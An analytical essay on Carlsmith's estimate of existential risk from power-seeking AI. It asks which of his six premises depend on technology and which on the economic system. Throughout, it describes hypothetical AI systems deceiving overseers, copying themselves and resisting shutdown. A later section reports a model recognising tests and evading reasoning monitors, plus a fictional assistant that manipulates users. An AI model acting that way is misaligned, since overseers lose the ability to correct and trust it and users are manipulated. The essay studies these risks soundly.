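# How much of the AI misalignment risk estimate depends on the economic system?

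## The six-premise argument and the question about economic systems

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its designers did not intend. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI worry most that very capable systems will gather power to serve such objectives and that people will lose the ability to stop them. Estimates of this risk often use premise-based decomposition, which involves splitting the outcome into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and estimated its probability at about 5% by 2070.

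Some of his premises are mostly about how AI systems work. Others depend on what companies, governments and individuals decide to do with those systems, and some of the pressures on those decisions come from the economy. So it is reasonable to ask how much of the 5% would remain if the economy were different.

### Misalignment and power-seeking

Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor named Bob. Bob and his employer each want money for themselves. The arrangement works without changing what Bob wants, because the employer pays him for the job and keeps him away from the company's bank account, while the law and social pressure discourage theft. If Bob became much better at hacking or escaping detection, these precautions might no longer protect the account.

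Bob stealing is a different kind of problem from Bob doing his job badly, and Carlsmith draws the same distinction for machines. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it was still pursuing the objective its designers intended. Misaligned behaviour, in his sense, comes from the system's objectives and can be entirely competent.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town suffer, but the system does not try to stop engineers from correcting it. The danger grows if the system also tries to gain or keep power in unintended ways, for instance by copying itself to other computers, acquiring money, deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown.

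Carlsmith's explanation of why an AI would seek power rests on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well in pursuit of a flawed objective will tend to see a use for power. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps because this helped them win. The game was simple, and its designers had not tried to discourage the behaviour. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might, for example, produce systems that never consider plans to seize power. He lists this step among those where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

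### APS systems and practical PS-alignment

The argument concerns a particular class of machine, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
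- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people and the real world would bring about.

An APS system does not have to match humans at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. A system can also have some of the three properties without the others. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as an agentic planner only if it writes the plan to advance its own objectives.

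Carlsmith then defines two standards for a safe APS system, using PS for power-seeking. A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. It is practically PS-aligned if it will not do so on any input it actually receives once deployed, meaning once it leaves the laboratory and begins to influence the world. A practically PS-aligned system might therefore still seek power in unintended ways on inputs it never receives.

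Carlsmith's premises use the practical standard. It is easier to reach because people can restrict what a system encounters and what it can do, much as Bob's employer controls access to the account. It is also less secure, because it depends on those restrictions holding.

### The six premises

Every premise describes something that happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

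1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%). Carlsmith based this on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on studies by his colleagues and on expert opinion. He invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own figures.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%). Planning and strategic awareness look useful for much of the work that people want machines to do. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly, so the premise also holds if customers care nothing for these properties but the cheapest way to build a useful system happens to produce them. The remaining 20% is mostly the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the same work.
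3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build ones that would not be, yet still look attractive to deploy (40%). This premise compares two difficulties. Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very hard, but he was much less sure about the practical kind. He thought that ordinary testing would expose many faults, and that decision-makers would have reasons to avoid systems they did not trust.
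4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars (65%). That is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. On the other side, Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and give warning, and he noted that almost everyone involved would have reason to avoid a mistake of this size.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%). No single machine has to rule the world for this to happen. No single human rules the world either, and chimpanzees still have little say in it.
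6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%). Carlsmith said that he had not thought about this one very much.

The multiplication runs as follows.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
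| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Harm above $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Why each figure depends on the ones before it

A conditional probability is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. With a vertical bar for "given", the chance that all six premises are true is

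P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5).

Carlsmith's fourth figure is a 65% chance that power-seeking machines cause trillion-dollar damage by 2070, assuming that people can build APS systems, want to build them, and find safe ones much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive. By his numbers, those three conditions have a 20.8% chance of all holding, and the chance that they hold and the damage follows is 13.5%. He said that the probability of such failures "goes up a lot" once one assumes the second and third premises.

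The premises therefore do not have to be independent, but changing one can alter the others. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises and left out the one about incentives. His figure for the alignment premise fell from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. If strong incentives have an 80% chance and the alignment premise is 40% likely when they exist, an overall 35% requires the premise to be about 15% likely when they do not (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). Carlsmith did not state the 15%, which is inferred from his rough, rounded numbers. It suggests that, in his estimate, the difficulty of alignment is tied to how badly people want the systems.

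### How firm the numbers are

Carlsmith called the figures subjective and unstable, and said his premises lacked the precision a real forecasting question would need. When he entered low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also warned that he and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

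The 5% estimate leaves out catastrophes that power-seeking AI could cause without all six premises being true, for example if a dangerous system escaped from a laboratory that never meant to deploy it. Carlsmith thought a further percentage point or two might cover such cases. Some critics add that long chains of premises bias estimates downward, a problem known as the multiple stage fallacy. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his total to more than 10%. The note did not give a new figure for each premise, so a step-by-step examination of the estimate has to use the April 2021 figures.

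Those numbers date from when Carlsmith's example of a large language model was GPT-3, and later developments affect the 65% for feasibility most. The structure of his argument has lasted better. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) contains a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, although the two sets are not identical. For example, the review lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

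Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, in a project funded by Carlsmith's employer. Carlsmith (2023) reported their combined answers from May of that year in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%, although their six answers multiply to only about 0.2%. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that they were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps, which a comparison of his overall 5% with their 1% would have hidden.

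### The question about economic systems

An economic system determines who owns productive resources, who decides on investment, and what rewards or pressures those decision-makers face. Under market capitalism, private owners hold most firms, invest for profit, and compete for customers. In a socialist planned economy, the public owns the firms and planners direct investment. Market socialism keeps markets but puts firms under public or cooperative ownership, so ownership and competition can change separately. Most real economies mix features of these systems.

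Suppose people developed the same AI in an economy without private ownership and market competition. The training methods, computing power and scientific understanding of the systems would be the same, and only the ownership, investment decisions and pressures on decision-makers would differ. Which of Carlsmith's six probability estimates would change?

It is not obvious from Carlsmith's text how his figures would change under a different economic system. He lists profit as one possible motive for deploying a risky system, along with power for one's country, prestige, the thrill of discovery, the hope of curing diseases and the fear that somebody else will get there first. A planned economy would weaken the profit motive but could leave the others in place. Some figures might even rise, since Carlsmith counts lost sales and legal liability among the pressures that keep unsafe systems out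 of use, and both may work differently where no private firm stands to lose money. People who disagree about whether capitalism is the main problem are partly disagreeing about these figures and how much each would change.

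## Tests for telling technical premises from institutional ones

To work out which of Carlsmith's figures would change under a different economic system, one has to know what each premise depends on. A dam makes a simpler first case than an AI system. Suppose that an engineer wants to estimate the chance of a disaster at a planned dam. She splits it into three premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

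1. The rock under the dam leaks once the reservoir fills.
2. Nobody repairs the leak before the dam breaks.
3. The resulting flood is a disaster.

The premise about the rock is technical. Its probability depends on the strength of the rock, so it would stay about the same if another kind of economy built the same dam in the same place. In an argument about AI, the probability of a technical premise depends on how AI systems work. The premise about repairs is institutional because its probability depends on what people and organisations choose to do. The premise about the disaster is evaluative because it concerns whether an outcome is good or bad. If nobody lived in the valley, two people could agree on every fact about the flood and still disagree about whether it was a disaster, because one of them wanted the river to run freely again.

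Institutional premises should be divided further by the kind of pressure they assume. Market-specific pressure exists only because private owners compete for profit, as when a power company puts off a repair so that it can undercut another company's prices. Rivalry pressure comes from competition of any kind, including competition between states, armies or public laboratories. For example, a government might rush to finish a dam because a neighbouring country plans to build one on the same river. Ending private ownership could remove the power company's reason for delay, but not the government's reason to rush. People also make mistakes when they have no competitor.

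### The sorting procedure

The following steps put a premise into one of these classes:

1. Choose a specific economic system to compare with the present one.
2. Hold the technology fixed.
3. Read what the author says would make the premise false.
4. Ask whether the probability would change under the comparison system, and why.
5. If people's decisions affect the probability, work out whether market-specific pressure, rivalry pressure or ordinary human error drives them.
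6. Split any premise that mixes kinds.

### Fixing the comparison

"Not capitalism" is too vague to serve as a comparison. If a ministry owned the dam, it would have no shareholders asking it to save money on repairs, but its minister might have promised to open the dam by a certain date. Whether the leak would get more attention depends on which alternative the engineer has in mind. For AI, at least four alternatives are worth distinguishing.

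| Comparison system | Do private firms compete for profit? | Do rival states remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly regulated markets | Yes, within stricter legal limits | Yes |
| State-directed markets | Yes, but the state steers investment | Yes |
| Central planning in each country | No | Yes |
| One international public project | Not in the work that the project covers | Only if some states stay outside it |

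Tightly regulated markets are still capitalist, so if a premise became much less likely under that comparison alone, the danger would come more from weak regulation than from private ownership. Carlsmith mentions the drug industry, where companies have a lot to gain from being first but have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces prevent it. At the other end of the table, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggested in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that nations could develop advanced AI together, as they study particle physics together at the European laboratory CERN. They expected this to make an arms race between nations less likely. Central planning within each country would not do that by itself.

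The technology has to stay the same in both economies. If the country with the public dam also had better drilling equipment, its lower chance of failure might come from the drills rather than from public ownership. So the engineer imagines the same rock, equipment and knowledge of geology, and lets only people's decisions differ, including what they choose to build with that equipment.

Holding the technology fixed leaves out the economy's influence on how quickly technology improves and which problems researchers get money to study. The procedure can therefore show how two economies would handle the same AI systems, but not whether both would have invented them.

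### Reading the reasons for doubt

The reasons for doubting a premise are a better guide than its name to whether it is technical or institutional. Suppose the engineer gives a 30% chance to a premise she calls "seepage". If the other 70% comes from surveys that found solid granite, the premise is technical. If it comes from her confidence that the owner will pay to seal the cracks, the premise is largely institutional. Her reasons describe how the premise could turn out false, which makes it easier to ask whether a different economy would make that outcome more likely.

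Carlsmith's premises are easier to sort as technical or institutional than most authors' are, because for several of them he says where the remaining probability comes from. When an author gives only a number, we have to guess at the reasoning behind it.

The next step is to ask whether the premise's probability would change under the comparison system. A premise can be institutional even if its probability stays the same. For example, inspectors at a private dam and a public one may be equally likely to misread a gauge at the end of a long shift. The chance of a missed leak would then be the same in both economies, but the premise that a leak will be missed would still be institutional, because the chance depends on people and a second inspector would lower it.

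Carlsmith's figures are also so unstable that a shift of two or three percentage points in a single premise would mean little.

### Finding what drives the decisions

One way to find the pressure behind a decision is to ask what the decision-maker fears losing, and to whom. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe several industrial disasters that illustrate this. In the 1960s, Ford was losing customers to foreign carmakers, so it set out to design and manufacture the Pinto in only 25 months. The car's fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people, after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell. Both are cases of market-specific pressure, because the companies feared losing money.

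Rivalry pressure can be just as strong without a market. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt weapons that act without human control only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders accepting a 10% chance of human extinction because they believe that holding back would mean a 99% chance of losing a war.

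Rivalry pressure can also change while the economic system stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state's own behaviour affects how likely its adversary is to race towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Two capitalist countries could reduce this pressure by reaching an agreement, without changing who owns anything.

Some disasters happen with little competition of either kind. Hendrycks and his co-authors give three examples:

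- The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely died down. NASA, the American space agency, had developed a habit of keeping up the pace of launches, and it went ahead despite evidence of possibly fatal flaws.
- At the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which the Soviet state ran, a poorly prepared night crew mishandled a safety test in April 1986.
- In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores because of a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died.

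The Sverdlovsk case is less clear-cut than the other two. Human error in maintenance caused the leak, but a military laboratory working with anthrax exists at least partly because states fear each other. The disasters in this section cannot show how often each pressure leads to harm, because Hendrycks and his co-authors picked them as illustrations. The disasters do show that none of the three drivers is necessary for a catastrophe.

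### Splitting a mixed premise

"Nobody repairs the leak before the dam breaks" can come true in two ways. The inspectors may miss the leak, or they may report it and the owner may put off the repair to save money. Suppose that the inspectors miss 20% of leaks. They report the other 80%, and the private owner delays for too long in a quarter of those cases. The probability of the premise is then

20% + (80% × 25%) = 40%.

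Now suppose that a public owner, who also has a budget but no competitors, would delay for too long in only 10% of the reported cases. The probability becomes

20% + (80% × 10%) = 28%.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, more than two thirds of the premise would remain under public ownership, because half of it is unrelated to money and a public owner would still delay some repairs. Without the split, someone might call the whole premise "cost-cutting" and expect it to disappear.

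Real cases can be harder to split. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a technical failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that later investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad next to competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit because of its poor market prospects.

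At least three things contributed to this crash. The engineers did not trust the brakes to work smoothly, which was a technical problem. They worried about rival companies, which was a pressure specific to markets. They also worried about their jobs, as engineers at a public laboratory with a sceptical director could too. Planned public funding might have reduced the worry about rivals but not the worry about jobs.

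### Three mistakes in sorting

Institutional premises concern human arrangements rather than facts of engineering, and those arrangements need not be capitalist. Many of the best-known examples of cut corners involve companies, but Chernobyl was a state project, and one side of the Cold War arms race had a socialist planned economy. If an institutional premise depends on rivalry between states, a change of economic system may leave it almost untouched. The change may even make the problem worse, for instance if the new system gave armies more control over research.

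Carlsmith's premise about "strong incentives" is partly technical, because he uses the phrase broadly enough to cover limits on what anyone can build. Its title could lead readers to class it as purely institutional, since the phrase suggests customers and profits. In a footnote, he gives the example of people who want tables when the only ones anyone can make are flammable. There are then incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones. Whether a safe table is possible depends on the materials. His main reason for doubting the premise is that specialised tools might do the same work, which is also mostly a claim about what the technology can do.

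When an argument has an end date, people may mistake delay for prevention. Suppose the engineer estimates the chance that the dam will fail within 50 years. If a country filled its reservoir more slowly, the dam might fail in the 55th year instead of the 45th. Her estimate would drop, although the same flood would still happen.

Carlsmith's premises all end in 2070, so an economy that developed AI more slowly would appear safer because of the cutoff. He says that his main arguments do not require the technology to arrive by any particular date, and that later dates would raise his figures. Delay does prevent harm if people use the time to solve the problem, and Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. The test for separating the two effects is whether slower development would still lower the probability if the argument had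 no end date.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Earlier ways of sorting AI risks partly overlap with the categories above. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, analysts usually divided the risks into accidents, in which an AI system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which somebody uses one unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They gave the example of Europe's railways in 1914, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. The timetables were so tightly connected that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped bring about the First World War.

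Their remedy was to add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the technology. This gives a useful test, because changing one person's behaviour could greatly reduce the risk of an accident or misuse but would leave a structural risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The same test can separate human error from pressure in the dam example. The cause was error if replacing one careless inspector would have saved the dam, and pressure if any replacement would have faced the same owner and budget.

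However, the structural category is too broad to answer the question about economic systems, because it includes both Uber's fear of its competitors and an army's fear of its adversaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the two differently when they discuss solutions. Within a country, legislatures and courts can regulate everyone at once, but no comparable authority can regulate countries. This is a good reason to separate market-specific pressure from rivalry pressure, since regulation might reduce market-specific pressure but barely affect rivalry pressure.

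The boundaries are also vague. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, acknowledges that most harms have some structural causes, so a category for risks in which such causes are "especially important" has no clear edge. The word "accident" is vague too. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person observed that negligence seems to fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Calling something an accident therefore does not show whether its cause was technical, commercial or neither.

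### Classifying by accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They borrowed the approach from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers branch from one failure into all its possible causes. Their tree consists of five questions about the people who created the technology.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
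|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

If the answer to every question is yes, the risk is type 6, state weaponisation. The tree has a place for every possible harm, but Critch and Russell point out that this does not make a classification useful, since one could also sort every harm by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

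The tree is good at finding harms that no single decision caused. Its example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. The tree is less helpful for judging the role of the economy, because its category of wilful indifference covers creators who ignore harm while pursuing "profit or influence", so it groups companies seeking revenue with agencies seeking status.

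The "worse than expected" type also mixes technical and commercial causes. It includes the central alignment problem of a system that learns to deceive people because its training rewards their approval. It also includes a fictional email assistant trained on how often users send the replies it suggests. The assistant learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users rely on it more. How training on that measure leads to manipulation is a technical question, but the company chose to measure use instead of well-being.

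Unclear accountability is not evidence of market causes. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which nobody can be held to account for harm from AI. One is that teams and levels of management share responsibility until no single person has to answer for the result, which can happen in a ministry as well as in a company.

### Race, organisation and rogue AI

The classification in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, comes closest to the division into technical and institutional risks that Carlsmith's premises need. It has four categories, which are malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. According to the paper, rogue AIs, meaning systems that escape human control, raise more technical problems than the other categories do. Organisational risks correspond fairly well to ordinary human error, and the examples include Challenger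 and Chernobyl. Malicious use is institutional because it depends on what people choose to do, but terrorists and dictators may not be responding to competition.

The AI race category combines military and corporate races, but this matters little here because the chapter discusses them separately. A bigger obstacle is that the categories describe the immediate causes of a catastrophe, and the chapter stresses that these causes contribute to each other. In one of its examples, which involves three of the four categories, a company in a race spends less on information security, someone steals its AI system, and a malicious group uses it.

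Even the most technical category contains institutional premises. The explanation of why rogue AIs might seek power is a short chain of premises much like Carlsmith's on incentives, alignment and power-seeking. It includes the claim that flawed agents may look attractive to deploy partly because of "competitive pressures". Finding out how much of the category depends on the economy therefore requires sorting its premises one at a time.

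## Sorting the premises on feasibility and incentives

Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be both possible and financially feasible. Possibility depends on whether anyone can find a way to make machines that plan and act at the required level. Financial feasibility depends on what the systems cost and how much somebody could afford to pay. His 65% covers both claims together, so they need separating.

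The scientific claim is technical. A training method that works in a company's data centre would also work in a ministry's, given the same chips and data. Much of the financial claim is technical too, because the cost of a system depends on how efficient the chips and training methods are. But it also depends on whether someone would pay. Suppose the first APS system would cost $200 billion. Private investors would pay if they expected to earn back more than that. A government could raise the same sum through taxes, and might do so to strengthen its army even if the system never made a profit. The premise would then be true in both economies, even if nobody built the system.

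The forecast behind the 65% is harder to separate from the economy. Carlsmith cites a model by Ajeya Cotra, which started from the human brain and extrapolated from the growth of machine learning systems. It gave a probability above 65% that "transformative" AI would exist by 2070. He also cites users of the forecasting website Metaculus, whose median date for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038, and experts who in 2017 gave much lower figures for some versions of the question than for others. All of these forecasts were made about a world where private companies pay for much of the research. Larger systems cost more to train, so their growth depends partly on spending.

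### Owners, planners and computing power

The argument that private ownership speeds up AI starts with computing capital, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Under capitalism, whoever owns this capital keeps the income from it. Microsoft, Meta and Google spend large sums on computing because they expect to profit from owning it. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of national income on computers, but the officials who made that decision would gain little more than any other citizen, so they would have less reason to make it.

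The weakest step is the claim that planners gain little. Governments want security, control and economic growth as well as income, and officials who deliver what the leadership wants can expect promotion. The Chinese state sets many of its AI industry's priorities and directs part of the investment, through programmes such as its national AI development plan and Made in China 2025. But China has state-directed markets, so it cannot show what a fully planned economy would do. In the United States, private companies lead AI development, but the government subsidises chip factories and buys AI for its armed forces.

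Governments also have reasons to go slowly that companies lack. A company that replaces its workers with machines saves their wages, but a government that lets this happen everywhere has to deal with the unemployment. A company can also leave the rest of society to bear most of the harm from an accident. So private ownership probably brings AI sooner, although how much sooner is unknown. The Soviet nuclear and space programmes show that a planned economy can move fast when its leaders care enough.

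All of this concerns when APS systems arrive. It would affect whether they arrive at all only if no public body would ever pay for them, or if people used the extra time to stop the research for good. But Carlsmith's 2070 deadline turns a delay into a lower probability. To see how much lower, suppose that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year and adds up to 65% between 2021 and 2070. If another economy moved at half the speed, its chance by 2070 would be about 41%, because it would have made only half as many attempts:

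1 − √(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.41.

The slower economy would reach 65% in 2119. The model is crude, and half speed is an invented figure, but it shows that the economic system could have made a large difference to premise 1 as it looked in 2021. The difference is smaller now because the technology is much closer to the threshold.

### How close are present systems?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing reporting by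 The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Companies' own records show slower and less even progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that scores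 on a capabilities index from the research institute Epoch AI had risen 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version.

Whether any of these systems is already an APS system depends on all three of Carlsmith's properties.

Agentic planning is the easiest premise to grant. Carlsmith includes even systems that take on an objective only when someone gives them a task, so a coding agent that works for hours towards an assigned goal probably qualifies.

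Strategic awareness is less certain. A strategically aware system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both results fit a system that understands something of its own situation, but neither is evidence that it makes plans about gaining power.

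Most of the doubt concerns advanced capability, which requires a system to outperform the best humans at a task that brings power and to automate that task almost completely. Hacking is the nearest candidate. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but that threshold measures how dangerous a model's abilities are, not whether it can do everything the best hackers do. The gap is clearer in scientific research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff judged useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

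In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam made a broader case against the benchmarks. Using figures from inside the companies, he calculated that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster. Even so, a system that fails one short task in five has not automated the job, so his figures are a good reason to doubt that present systems meet Carlsmith's standard.

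Neither Kapoor nor Naam was discussing APS systems, and the premise is about 2070. Starting from Naam's lower estimate of present ability, 16 minutes, thirteen doublings would give more than 2,000 hours, or about a working year. AI systems would reach that level in 2039 at one doubling a year, or in 2065 at one doubling every three years. The calculation assumes that progress continues and that long tasks require much the same abilities as short ones, which METR's results on judgement give some reason to question. Still, someone who is sceptical about AI abilities in 2026 could accept the premise for 2070.

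### What the evidence does to the 65%

The 65% estimate is right today only if there is about a one-in-three chance that AI stays below the APS threshold for the next 44 years. That is hard to defend after the progress since 2021. About 90% seems more reasonable, although this is a judgement not derived directly from any measurement. The superforecasters already gave 80% in 2023.

The same evidence weakens the link between premise 1 and the economic system. An economy that took over today's chips, models and knowledge would not have to repeat the investment that produced them. It could progress much more slowly and still reach the threshold before 2070. In the calculation above, it would fail to do so only if each doubling took more than three years.

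Researchers still dispute how strongly future progress depends on spending. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But Naam points to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

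If METR is right, a public laboratory with the same models could get much of the same boost, whereas Imas and Garicano's explanation implies that an economy that spent less would fall behind sooner. The two explanations overlap, since using AI for research is expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

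Some technical doubt about premise 1 remains, over whether AI can handle judgement and open-ended work. As AI improves, a larger share of the remaining doubt is institutional. People could halt the research by agreement or wreck it in a war. A halt would need cooperation between rival states, so rivalry pressure matters more to it than private ownership does.

### Three reasons to expect APS systems

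Premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate advanced capabilities such as research and strategy. He asks whether they will do so with machines that plan and understand power or with some other kind, and gives three reasons to expect the former.

He puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning helps in complicated, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. Many valuable tasks are like this, including running experiments, selling products and winning wars. Strategic awareness helps a system understand the people it works with and find ways to reach its goals. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it can plan which information to gather.

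Another reason is that the available techniques may favour such systems. Developers often lack the data to train a separate machine for every task, and it may be cheaper to train one general system that understands how the world works and then adapt it to particular jobs. Training on large amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic position.

Finally, planning and strategic awareness may appear as byproducts. If planning helps to predict text, a system trained only to predict text might learn to plan without its developers knowing. Separate systems might also behave like a single agent when they interact, although nobody designed them to.

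All three reasons count as "incentives" in Carlsmith's broad sense, in which people have an incentive to make flammable tables if there is demand for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material. The demand for tables depends on institutions, but which material is cheapest depends on the materials themselves. In premise 2, the demand is for automated work, and planning, like the flammable wood, is the cheapest way to meet it.

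| Reason | What it turns on | Likely effect of a different economic system |
|---|---|---|
| Planning is useful | Which tasks need planning | Small, because armies and public laboratories have the same tasks |
| Available techniques favour it | Which training methods work best and cost least | Small, unless decision-makers will pay more for another method |
| It appears as a byproduct | What systems learn in training | None, if the training is the same |

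### Where the 20% doubt comes from

Carlsmith's main doubt, that specialised tools might do the same work, is technical as well. He thinks people have often been wrong to assume that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do the same job. Self-driving cars in 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on, though it was natural to expect that driving would require it.

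Carlsmith imagines replacing a company's chief executive with several specialised programs that work together. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into smaller tasks. No single program has the goal of running the company, but the programs together may still plan and understand power as an APS system does. People could do some of the steps themselves as a check, but they would slow the system down, so there would be pressure to remove them.

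None of this doubt concerns whether private owners want profit. The demand for automation would have to fall a long way before it mattered much. Suppose that a planned economy had a 90% chance of wanting advanced automation strongly, where Carlsmith treats the demand as certain. If the 80% chance that APS systems are the way to provide it stayed the same, the premise would fall to

90% × 80% = 72%.

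The 90% is invented, and it may be too low for any economy with rivals. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen claimed in 2018 that autonomous agents are what "we and the free market" want. His examples include a machine that makes money on the stock market, but also a drone that kills Osama bin Laden on sight instead of reporting where he was an hour ago. An army would want that drone under any economic system.

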